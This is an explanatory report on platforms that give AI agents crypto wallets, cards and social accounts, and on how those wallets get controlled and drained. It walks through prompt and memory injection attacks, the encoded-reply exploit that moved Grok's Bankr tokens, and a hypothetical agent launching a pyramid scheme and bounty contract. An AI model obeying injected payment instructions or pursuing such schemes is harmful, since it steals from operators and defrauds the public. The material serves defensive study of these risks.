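# Governing platforms that give AI agents wallets and social media accounts

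## What agent launchpads are and what they hand over

An agent launchpad is an online service that lets people without programming skills launch an AI agent. It combines a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a wallet, access to a social media account and other tools, so the agent can hold money, post under its own name and use outside services. Most launchpads come from the cryptocurrency industry. Two of the best known are Virtuals Protocol, which began launching agents in 2024, and Bankr, which people use by chatting with it or tagging it on the social network X. Payment companies and AI developers have since added spending features to mainstream assistants, including ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

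An agent's operator is the person or company that launches it and sets its instructions. Several intermediaries stand between the operator and the people the agent affects: the launchpad, the company that runs the model, the wallet provider, the social platform and often a payment network. Each supplies one part of the agent and is a possible control point, a place where someone can see, limit or stop what the agent does. Much of the debate over governing these platforms concerns which intermediary should use that power and who should bear the losses when none of them does.

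### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it a goal and carries out the actions its text requests. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes such agents as taking instructions in ordinary language, planning actions and connecting to outside resources through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a post on X or a payment. The model writes a request, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step, without a person having to approve each one.

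The operator's instructions and material from strangers both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore put instructions in an email or a reply on X that the agent may follow, which is called prompt injection. For this reason, Base's *Virtuals Plugin*, a technical guide to running Virtuals agents from an AI assistant, treats every message, link and attachment in an agent's inbox as untrusted and directs the assistant to show links to the user instead of following them.

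The money is usually on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and update by agreement. Base, which published that guide, is a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase set up. Programs called smart contracts are also stored on the ledger and can hold and send assets automatically. A token is an asset that such a contract tracks, and anyone can issue one. A wallet holds the private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, and anyone who can use the key can spend the money.

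Marino and Juels write that blockchains generally lack the chokepoints of ordinary finance, where a bank can halt a payment, freeze an account or reverse a mistake. They note exceptions, including exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money, companies that keep keys for their customers, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar), who can often freeze balances. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone can open an account and move funds without registration or identification, which suits software particularly well.

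### One launch, step by step

Suppose an operator wants an agent that posts sardonic market commentary on X and does some trading. The operator first signs in to Virtuals by approving a signature from an existing crypto wallet. Base's documented login procedure takes a wallet address and a signature, but not the operator's name. Creating the agent then requires a name and a description for it; a picture is optional.

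The model can come from several places. According to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026), operators can run an agent in Virtuals' hosted console or connect one that already runs elsewhere. Operators who run their own agent generally bring their own model. In OpenSea's *Set up an onchain agent*, they paste in an API key, a password for metered access, from OpenAI, Anthropic or the privacy-focused provider Venice, or they run a model on their own machine. The model provider handles the text sent with the key but doesn't hold the wallet or the X account.

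Each Virtuals agent comes with a wallet from Privy, a company that runs wallets on its servers for other firms' products. The operator attaches a "signer", a second key that the software generates on the operator's computer, and approves it once in a browser. According to Privy, the agent can then trade, pay and hire other agents without a human approving each transaction. Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide* presents the creator as the wallet's only owner, and it marks the spending policies, lists of approved recipients and rate limits that would restrain the agent as "coming soon". The operator funds the wallet through Coinbase, by card or by a transfer from another wallet.

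Two more steps let the agent act outside crypto. Virtuals gives it an email address and a tool that extracts the one-time codes websites send to confirm a login or a new account, so it can pass a check that many sites use to establish that a person is present. Once the operator adds a payment method through the payment company Stripe, the agent can also get single-use Visa card numbers through the service agentcard.ai. The card account has a total spending limit, which can be as low as one dollar. But according to Base's documentation, the same login token works for issuing cards and changing the limit, so software holding that token can raise the limit as well as spend under it.

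The agent posts publicly through an account on X, which the operator registers and gives the agent's software permission to use. Own Your Mind's *Virtuals Protocol*, an independent guide for people who do not code, recommends opening the account and building a following before creating the agent, because agents with an established audience do better when their token goes on sale.

The last step, launching a token, is optional. The operator picks a ticker symbol, Virtuals prepares the launch, and the operator confirms it at a link. In the standard launch Coin Bureau describes, traders use Virtuals' own currency, VIRTUAL, to buy the new token from a bonding curve, a contract that sets the price by formula. Once the curve has collected 42,000 VIRTUAL, trading moves to a pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Part of the fee on each trade can go to the agent's wallet. Buyers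 get no automatic claim on a company or on the agent's software or income.

Bankr does most of this in response to a single post. Someone tags @bankrbot on X and asks for a token. A language model interprets the request, Privy creates a wallet linked to that person's X account, and a separate protocol issues the token. In 2025 that protocol was Clanker; Bankr's *How Do I Launch a Token?* now names Doppler. The user never handles a key. The request can also come from another bot. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) recounts how Grok, the chatbot built into X, triggered Bankr by answering a question about tokens. Bankr gave Grok a wallet and launched a token called DebtReliefBot. Privy, which sells the wallets and so has a commercial interest in the story, counted 96,000 traders in under two weeks. A post by one company's bot had led another company's bot to issue a financial asset,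 with X serving as the user interface, the identity check and the place of publication.

Bankr advertises the result as a way for agents to pay for themselves. Trading fees from the token go into the agent's wallet and pay for its language model, so the agent keeps running for as long as people trade the token. An agent funded this way has a constant financial incentive to attract attention, regardless of the instructions in its description.

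### Hosted launchpads, toolkits and payment features

Virtuals and Bankr are hosted launchpads, where the company runs the service and the operator types instructions. Developer toolkits require more work from the user. Coinbase's *AgentKit* is a software library for TypeScript and Python developers, who choose the model, agent framework, wallet provider and blockchain. It supports transfers, swaps, token launches and "arbitrary smart contract interactions". A toolkit's publisher supplies the code and may never learn what people build with it.

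OpenClaw makes this distinction less clear. It is an open-source assistant that people install and run on their own computers, adding abilities through plug-ins. Base explains that to add Bankr's plug-in, called a skill, the operator tells the agent in chat to install it, opens a Bankr account and creates a key. The agent then has a wallet on several blockchains and can launch tokens. Bankr thus provides the financial half of a launchpad to an agent it does not host. Any rule that assumes the launchpad runs the agent will not cover this arrangement.

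Payment features in mainstream assistants have the opposite default. With ChatGPT Wallet, agents pay without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user still has to review the items, see the total, pick a card, and approve with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). (Dots are OpenAI's personal agents.) Stripe's wallet for agents works similarly. The agent files a spending request and receives a one-time card or payment token only after the consumer approves the request in an app.

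These products are backed by card networks with decades of practice in reversing payments. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that Visa agreed in June 2026 to connect its systems to OpenAI's agents. Under the agreement, users decide how much an agent may spend, where it may shop and when it must ask first. Visa watches for fraud and deals with refunds and disputed charges. Unlike a buyer whose agent orders the wrong thing through such a system, the owner of a crypto wallet that has signed a bad transaction usually has no one to complain to.

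Agent launchpads and mainstream companies are becoming more alike in what they let agents do. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval, and Steele reports that OpenAI also intends to give its agents more control eventually. Virtuals agents already have Visa cards. EconoTimes' *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bankr connected its chat service to customers' Coinbase accounts, through which eligible users can trade crypto, stocks and futures. For now, the clearest difference is that the mainstream companies require approval for each purchase, which they regard as a starting point.

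### From Truth Terminal to self-hosted agents

The launchpad business began with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. In 2024 it acquired a crypto wallet containing a joke token called GOAT. It promoted the token, and the holding rose to more than $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. Building such an agent still took technical skill. Virtuals Protocol, which grew out of an earlier crypto project called PathDAO, launched on Base in October 2024 (Noda, 2026) and removed most of that requirement.

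In an early launch checklist from Virtuals Protocol, the operator pressed a button marked "Create a New AI Agent", bought part of the token supply, told friends and investors, and announced the agent on X. One version of the procedure took between 30 minutes and two hours.

Competitors followed in 2025. Eliza Labs, the company behind the ElizaOS agent framework, opened a no-code launcher called Auto.fun, and Bankr let users launch from the X feed. In 2026 much of the attention shifted to OpenClaw and other agents that people host themselves, while Virtuals began presenting itself as a provider of wallets, cards and a marketplace where agents sell each other services. In February 2026, Virtuals announced it would pay out up to $1 million a month to qualifying agents.

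### The size of the market

Agent counts are a poor measure of activity. Virtuals reported more than 18,000 agents across its ecosystem in February 2026, but Coin Bureau cautions that this total doesn't show how many were active. Launch counts on Bankr are easy to inflate because a standard account can issue up to 50 tokens a day, Bankr covers the network fees, and no token has to be linked to an agent.

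Fees are harder to fake, though they track trading in tokens more than anything agents do. The analytics site DefiLlama records the combined fees that Bankr and its token creators earned each month:

| Month | Fees |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | $45,927 |
| January 2026 | $5.75 million |
| February 2026 | $11.34 million |
| April 2026 | $1.11 million |
| May 2026 | $8.56 million |
| September 2026 | $3.45 million |
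| October 2026 | $996,010 |
| November 2026 (part of month) | $196,933 |

A business that grows almost 250-fold in two months and loses nearly all of that growth by autumn is following speculative fashion. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Virtuals, whose fees totaled $529,198 in the 30 days before October 7, 2026.

Paid work by agents is smaller. Virtuals' own unaudited dashboard showed about 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in agent revenue by that date, or $1.79 a job before costs. One agent, Ethy AI, which automates crypto transactions, accounted for about 1.1 million of the jobs. Only about 2,000 agents had ever joined the marketplace. Virtuals has also promoted a larger figure, $479 million of "Agentic GDP", which Noda thought deserved serious scrutiny. The measure can include trades and payments between agents, so the same money can be counted each time it moves.

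Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and crypto are still very early in their meaningful integration, and that there is still no quantitative case for agents paying with crypto instead of through centralized systems. The mainstream products, by contrast, have had little use so far but can reach a very large audience. ChatGPT Wallet opened only to Pro subscribers in the United States, but OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

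## Who can move the money in an agent's wallet

Every crypto payment an agent makes needs a signature from a private key. Wallets differ in where that key is stored and what has to happen before anyone can use it. One party can sign, and another may be able to block a particular transaction before it goes out or freeze the whole wallet. Several companies may share these powers, or nobody may be able to block transactions or freeze the wallet.

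### Five wallet designs

| Design | Who can sign | Who can refuse a transaction | Who can freeze the wallet (besides a token's issuer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator holds the key | Any person or program with the key | Only the operator's own software | No one |
| Platform holds the key | The platform, when the agent or operator asks | The platform | The platform, and the operator if there is a pause switch |
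| Several parties split the key | Enough of the parties acting together | Any party whose share is necessary | The same parties, by withholding their shares |
| Smart contract with session keys | The owner, and the agent within limits | The contract | The owner, by canceling the agent's key |
| Wallet tied to a social account | The platform, when the account asks | The platform | The platform; the social network can only block requests |

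The simplest design stores the wallet's key in a file on the operator's computer. Erik Reppel, head of engineering at Coinbase's developer platform, told HODL FM that most agents with wallets worked this way and that attackers were already exploiting them. The weakness is real, though Coinbase sells an alternative. Base warns that if the key appears in the agent's prompt, any system with access to the prompt history could extract it, and whoever gets it can permanently take everything in the wallet. The wallet company MetaMask lets operators supply their own seed phrase, a list of words from which software derives the key. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, its program simulates each transaction and scans it for threats, but a thief who copies the words can load them into another program and skip those checks.

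A platform can keep a wallet's key away from the model by holding the key itself. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes a design in which the key stays on Coinbase's systems and the agent can only request a signature. Coinbase also screens transfers against US sanctions lists and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain. An attacker who steals the agent's login can still request payments, but only within the wallet's limits.

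Companies disagree about whether this amounts to custody, meaning control over the key. MetaMask keeps keys on its servers in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. It tells users they "retain self-custody", but its service can reject a transaction or hold it until the user approves. The question matters because some financial licensing rules depend on who has custody.

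In multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of a key and jointly produce a signature without revealing their shares to one another, so the key never has to exist in one piece. A thief with one share can't spend anything. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, uses key shares in its agent wallets and never exposes them to the agent. But splitting a key restrains a company only if someone else holds a share it needs. According to Eco, which sells stablecoin services, Coinbase also splits its agent keys, but keeps them inside a secure enclave and signs there once its own software approves the request. On that description, the operator holds no share, and the wallet works much like any other platform-held wallet.

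A smart-contract wallet is a program on the blockchain that checks each transaction against set rules before releasing money. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key with narrower powers, which BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, compares to a valet key for a car. The rules can limit time, spending and approved addresses, and an Ethereum upgrade called EIP-7702 makes these limits available to ordinary accounts too. The limits hold even if someone compromises the agent's software or the launchpad shuts down, but the contract will approve any payment within them, even a very unusual one. QuillAudits, a security firm, warns that a session key with wide permissions or a long life gives an attacker far more access than the owner intended, and that the contract's own code can contain flaws.

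On X, a public post serves as the payment instruction for a Bankr wallet, so anyone who can post from the account can request a payment. That includes a thief with the password or a chatbot that replies to strangers. The chatbot is more troubling because a stranger who can influence its replies may also be able to direct its money. X can block these requests by suspending the account, but it has no access to the wallet's key.

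### The policy layer

Prompt injection works on the model, so it can defeat limits written into the model's instructions. The policy layer consists of limits that ordinary code enforces outside the model. OpenSea advises operators to set these limits before funding the wallet. Allen and colleagues argue more broadly that guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs will be inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure.

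Read-only mode is the strictest control. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes an access key that still accepts prompts but gives the agent only tools for reading information, and rejects any request for a signature. This is enough for an agent that researches markets or writes about them. The mode is off unless the operator turns it on.

Spending caps allow payments but limit their size. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default caps of $500 per transaction and $500 over any 24 hours. Circle's default cap is 100 USDC, about $100, a month. Over 30 days, Bankr's default allows 150 times as much spending as Circle's. Neither company explains its figure, and the gap suggests that the industry has no settled view of how much an unattended agent should be able to spend.

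Recipient allowlists restrict where the money can go. Bankr offers one, also off by default, along with a switch that blocks direct calls to smart contracts but leaves built-in operations such as swaps available. Money can still reach recipients who aren't on an allowlist through token approvals. Many crypto services have the wallet approve a contract, which can later withdraw tokens without a new signature. Circle explains that an operator who puts a token's contract on the allowlist permits approvals to any spender, unless a separate rule restricts recipients. An approved spender can then use the approval outside Circle, where Circle's limits don't apply.

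Marino and Juels suggest co-signed wallets, which require a signature from a person or a more trusted agent in addition to the agent's own. The payment company MoonPay and the hardware wallet maker Ledger offer a similar arrangement in which the agent researches and prepares each trade, but a person must confirm every transaction on a physical device.

MetaMask asks for human approval more selectively. Its scanner rejects malicious transactions outright, and the service holds suspicious ones until the user approves them through a phone app or by email. MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it deemed safe. Approval does little good if people stop reading the requests, and Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive people into approving them without scrutiny.

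How well these controls work depends on who can change them. Before Circle accepts a new policy, it emails a one-time code to the address tied to the agent's session. If the agent can open that inbox, as Virtuals agents can open theirs, it can confirm a higher limit for itself. The operator should receive the code somewhere the agent can't reach.

### How a cap limits the loss

Suppose an attacker takes control of an agent and starts emptying its wallet. Let B be the balance, C the daily cap and D the number of days before anyone notices and stops the agent. The most the operator can lose is:

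loss ≤ min(B, C × D)

Part of a day counts as a whole one, because the attacker can take the day's full allowance in the first minute. For a wallet holding $50,000, the greatest possible losses are:

| Days before detection | No cap | $500 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 7 | $50,000 | $3,500 |
| 30 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| 100 or more | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A single transaction can empty a wallet that has no spending cap, so fast detection may not help at all. If spending is capped per period, halving the detection time reduces losses as much as halving the cap, at least until the balance runs out. A cap does little for an operator who launches an agent and forgets about it, because losses can continue unnoticed until the wallet is empty.

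Spending caps also block accidental overpayments. According to Marino and Juels, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A $500 limit on single transactions would have prevented this.

The formula holds only if every way of spending counts toward the cap and the attacker can't raise the cap. Circle's transfer limits, for example, cover USDC and its euro stablecoin, EURC, but not other tokens in the same wallet. Spending through old approvals can also fall outside the cap. The formula assumes a fixed balance too, so it fails if the operator keeps topping up the wallet and B grows during the theft.

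Keeping less money in the wallet is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't depend on any of this software. OpenSea recommends giving an agent only enough money for its current task and keeping the rest in a wallet it can't access. An operator who gives the agent $2,000 and keeps $48,000 elsewhere can't lose more than $2,000, however long the theft lasts. If all $50,000 were in the capped wallet, the operator could lose more than $2,000 by the fifth day.

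Neither approach limits how much other people can lose. An agent with a few dollars can promote a worthless token to thousands of followers, and their purchases will appear in its wallet as income.

### Payments without a checkout

Much of the interest in crypto for agents comes from payments too small for a card. x402 is an open standard that lets websites charge software for each request. It is named after the "Payment Required" status code, 402, in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate.

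In Coinbase's description of the process, the agent asks a server for something it sells, such as a data feed. The server replies with a price, a recipient and the forms of payment it accepts. The agent signs a payment and resends the request with the payment attached. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that verifies it. If the payment is valid, the server prepares the data, asks the facilitator to settle the payment and then delivers the data.

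Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* distinguishes "exact" payments, which charge the quoted amount, from "upto" payments, which authorize a maximum and let the facilitator collect any amount up to it, which suits metered services. To be cautious, a policy layer should count the maximum, since the agent has put that much at risk.

Circle stresses that x402 is a way to negotiate payments, not a payment system. Coinbase's payment sequence has no stage for refunds or disputes. The facilitator checks the payment, but no one in the exchange checks whether the agent needed the data or whether the data is any good. The wallet's own rules have to make those checks before the agent signs.

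By April 2026, x402 had handled 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, according to Coinbase figures that Eco cites. The average transaction was therefore about 30 cents. People won't scan a fingerprint for every purchase that small, so a spending cap and an allowlist are more realistic than human approval for these payments.

### How card payments differ

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase. The card network issues a payment token only after the user approves. The token stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

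Sellers can also refuse a purchase. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that a shop's fraud filter may still reject a purchase the user has approved. OpenAI has published guidance to help businesses recognize its agents, but some businesses don't want them. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets. A crypto payment doesn't need the recipient's consent, since anyone can send tokens to an address.

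Visa enforces the limits that users set for their agents, so its rules resemble a policy layer that the payment network runs. Global News reports that agents can use cards only at merchants OpenAI has approved, and that customers must approve each transaction during the beta stage. The approved-merchant rule works like a recipient allowlist, except that OpenAI writes the list.

Card payments can also be corrected afterward. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Global News that disputes would follow the same basic rules as before, which cover whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Those rules work well for theft and broken goods, but less well when the agent made a bad choice.

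In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, gives the example of a family vacation with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized each payment and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so it isn't clear who should bear the loss.

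Wagman expects users to stop approving every purchase, because an agent that needs such approval is little more than "a faster checkout button". According to Steele, OpenAI expects users to approve purchases in advance instead, by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period. ChatGPT Wallet would then rely on the same kinds of limits as a crypto wallet. The main remaining difference would be that a cardholder could still dispute a mistaken charge.

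### Whether blockchains create new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels go further than saying that crypto mistakes are hard to fix. They argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates categorically new ways for AI to cause harm. Their argument starts from four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government can readily halt a transaction or freeze an account.
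- **Immutability:** nobody can erase a transaction, or in most cases change a contract, once it is on the ledger.
- **Pseudonymity:** accounts belong to addresses and not to named people.
- **Trustless transactions:** a contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

To show how these combine with AI, Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They call the first danger autonomy, meaning that others can't easily stop the agent or undo what it did. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep attracting victims.

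Anonymity makes it hard to trace the scheme to the agent, and so to know which agent to shut down. It may also hide the AI's involvement, which would leave researchers unable to tell how common such schemes are. Automaticity helps the agent recruit people, because the contract guarantees payment and they don't have to trust the agent. In the worst version of the scenario, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that pays a bounty for killing them. An assassin wouldn't even need to know that an AI had made the offer.

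Marino and Juels raise several objections to their own argument. Freezable stablecoins make blockchains less sovereign than their reputation suggests, and exchanges often have to identify their customers. The public ledger can help investigators trace funds. Some contracts include an "escape hatch" for emergencies, and Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. They accept that these facts make the dangers milder, and they base several of their proposed defenses on them. But they note that users can turn to exchanges with weak identity checks or to mixers, which obscure where money came from, and an agent could learn to do the same.

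The wallet designs above don't depend on whether the danger of AI error and misalignment is overblown, or whether better training will solve it, as critics might argue. A cap protects against a model that misunderstands a request as well as one that pursues the wrong goal.

The hardest objection to answer is that agents may only be committing old crimes by new means, since people already run scam contracts that nobody can remove. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale, make their own errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Scale alone would only increase a familiar harm. Their case for a new kind of harm is stronger when no person intended it, because investigators and courts usually look for someone who did. The evidence for that case is thin so far, since the pyramid scheme is hypothetical and the real incidents they cite include an overpayment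 and a theft by an outsider.

How easily an agent on a hosted launchpad can be stopped depends largely on who holds the key to its wallet. If Coinbase or Bankr holds it, the company can refuse to sign transactions, and Bankr's users can also pause all transactions themselves. Marino and Juels's concern about autonomy applies more fully to agents that hold their own keys, especially those running on decentralized networks that no single company controls.

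A pause switch, however, does not affect what the agent has already put on the blockchain. If the agent has launched a token or deployed a contract, other people can keep buying the token or using the contract after the wallet freezes. Marino and Juels therefore propose kill switches inside the contracts that agents deploy, as well as limits on the agents' wallets. They also recommend testing agents for a tendency to create scam contracts before giving them access to money.

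## How agents with wallets have lost money

The best-documented losses are smaller and stranger than the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagined. In each theft or mistake, the wallet worked and the transaction was valid. The losses happened because the agent had faulty records of its own money or because the software accepted instructions from the wrong source.

### Lobstar Wilde's missing balance

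In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, released an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde on X. He gave it a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading software, and told it to do whatever it wanted. Within hours it had thousands of followers. Strangers issued a token in its name, put 5% of the supply in its wallet and directed the trading fees there too. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars of the token and giving it to people who begged for money in its replies. Pash published a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

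Then the session crashed. OpenClaw keeps recent messages in a transcript and longer-lived notes in files. When a transcript gets too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important to the files before it condenses the older messages. This transcript instead failed because it contained a tool call with a name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every request that included the call. Condensing the transcript also required a request to the model, so Pash had to start a new session. The files survived, but the agent had never written its token balance in them.

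Pash told the agent to read its old chats and carry on. The agent learned from them that it had a habit of giving tokens away, but not how many tokens its wallet already held. A stranger soon asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and only then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought and sent all of it.

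Some press reports attributed the transfer to a decimal error. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, attributes it to a misread request. Pash contradicts both explanations. He says the agent understood the request and read the balance correctly but had no earlier balance to subtract. Pash isn't a neutral witness, but he could inspect the transcript, and his account doesn't flatter him, since he admits that he was running an old release of OpenClaw and that the bug had apparently been fixed in a newer one.

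Estimates of what the tokens were worth on paper range from about $250,000 to Pash's $450,000. The recipient realized only about $40,000. Paper value multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, but a large sale pushes that price down. In a common type of trading pool, the contract keeps the product of its two reserves constant. If the pool holds T tokens and someone sells S more into it at once, then before fees:

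share of paper value received = T / (T + S)

Someone who sells as many tokens as the pool holds gets half the tokens' paper value, and someone who sells ten times as many gets one-eleventh. On the OECD's figure of $441,000, one-eleventh would be about $40,000. The real pool may have been a different size, but the example shows how a "$450,000 loss" can yield so little cash.

Pash may not have lost anything he had paid for. Nearly all the tokens were a gift from strangers, and the blunder made the agent more famous. People mocked the agent, traded its token and paid fees into its wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Pash doesn't mention getting any tokens back. People who bought the token during the excitement took on the risk that interest would fade.

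Pash controlled most of the safeguards that could have prevented the transfer. A payment tool that subtracted the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have sent the right amount. He could also have moved the free tokens to a wallet the agent couldn't use. A dollar cap would have helped only if it covered the agent's own token and could convert it to dollars, which not every wallet's cap does. OpenClaw's developers could have made the software save important facts regularly instead of waiting for the transcript to fill up.

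### False memories in ElizaOS agents

An agent's memory can also contain events that never happened. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, using agents they set up with ElizaOS, a framework from Eliza Labs. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in assets at the time.

The researchers divide an agent's context, the information its model works from at time t, into four parts:

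c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages or replies on X, k is fixed background knowledge, and h is the history of earlier interactions. Ordinary prompt injection corrupts p or d, while memory injection corrupts h, where a false entry can affect decisions long after the attack.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked an agent for money in a reply on X. The agent sent 0.001 ETH, the currency of Ethereum, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS had kept the private key away from the model, but the model could still call the payment tool. Marking text from X as untrusted data stopped this attack.

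The same defense failed against false memories. ElizaOS kept conversations from different users and apps in one database and supplied them to the model as background for later requests. The researchers planted a false record through the chat service Discord. When another user made a legitimate transfer request on X, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address instead. Nothing in that user's conversation would have looked suspicious.

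Patlan and colleagues then tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 135 multi-step blockchain tasks, using several hundred attacks. Prompt injection almost never worked against the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model. Telling the model to get the user's confirmation before paying was much less effective against memory injection than against prompt injection, because a false memory can include a false approval.

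Retraining a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples of these attacks worked better. It reduced their success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, or from about 103 of 121 attacks to two. However, the test covered only single-step tasks, and agents that manage money often have to carry out several steps.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The weakness in the shared database matters more, because it lets a stranger in one conversation redirect someone else's payment in another. Developers can keep users' histories separate, and a policy layer can check each recipient against a list that the agent's memory cannot change. But separating histories doesn't prevent every attack. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can alter a web-browsing agent's plan for its current task even when the agent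 keeps no history between sessions.

### How a public reply moved Grok's tokens

On May 4, 2026, Bankr sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. DRB is DebtReliefBot, the token that Bankr had launched after Grok's exchange with it in 2025. The transfer was worth between $155,000 and $200,000 at the time, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The attacker never had the private key. CryptoSlate pieced together the route from the transaction and posts on X, although the attacker's original prompt had already disappeared:

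1. Grok already had a Bankr wallet, which took orders from its X account.
2. The attacker sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which reportedly expanded the transfers it could make.
3. The attacker posted a payment instruction in code. Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot.
4. Bankr accepted the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

Grok's part was fairly ordinary, since people often ask chatbots to decode or translate things. The failure was treating the result as a payment order. The membership token created another problem, because anyone can send a token to a wallet. If owning one brings new powers, a stranger can grant those powers without asking the owner.

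Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored replies from Grok so that one language model could not trigger another. Bankr left out that block when it rewrote the agent. A routine test would have exposed the omission by sending an order from Grok's account and checking that Bankr refused it.

Bankr said afterward that it did not have custody of the wallet or hold its keys, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Even if that is right, Bankr's software determined whether Grok's reply counted as an order and could have rejected it. xAI, which develops Grok, could have prevented the chatbot from publishing commands addressed to a payment bot. But Bankr said no one at xAI administered the wallet, so there may have been nobody to turn on optional protections.

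Bankr has since put a stricter block on Grok's account. It also lets account owners disable orders from X replies and restrict access keys more tightly. But nobody was managing Grok's wallet, so a limit that applied by default would have been more useful. The transfer was more than 300 times Bankr's default cap of $500. If that cap had applied to Grok's wallet, it would have stopped the payment even if the hidden instruction went undetected.

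The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr said about 80% of the funds were later returned. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. The group called the incident theft, while some reports described the remaining 20% as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. That share was worth $31,000 to $40,000 at the prices CryptoSlate gives. The recovery seems to have depended on identifying him.

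### AIXBT and the compromised dashboard

AIXBT, an agent on Virtuals that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ETH (roughly $100,000) on March 18, 2025. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, which suggests that someone fed the agent a malicious instruction. The agent's maintainer, 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated it. He blamed a break-in to the team's control dashboard and said the core systems were unaffected, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025).

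The Block also reported that the agent sent the money after two "malicious replies", and said the attacker might have coaxed the agent through social media posts. There was no detailed technical account at the time. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes unauthorized dashboard access followed by malicious prompts.

Both explanations can be true if the intruder used the dashboard to instruct the agent. Making the model less likely to follow strangers' instructions would then have done little, because these instructions came through its operator's own controls. The team's response fits this explanation, since pausing the dashboard, changing servers and moving its keys make more sense after a break-in than after a post that tricked the agent.

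A compromised dashboard is the better-supported explanation, but the evidence for it is mainly 0rxbt's word, and he had a reason to prefer it. AIXBT's token fell more than 21% that day, and traders might forgive a hacked dashboard more easily than an agent that gives money to strangers.

Either way, the team could have limited the damage. Stronger access controls might have kept the intruder out, and a transfer cap that the dashboard could not change would have reduced the loss even if the intruder got in. The money came from what the team called a "simulation wallet", used to build model portfolios, but the ETH in it was real. Neither The Block nor the OECD reports that the team recovered any of it.

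### Moltbook's open database

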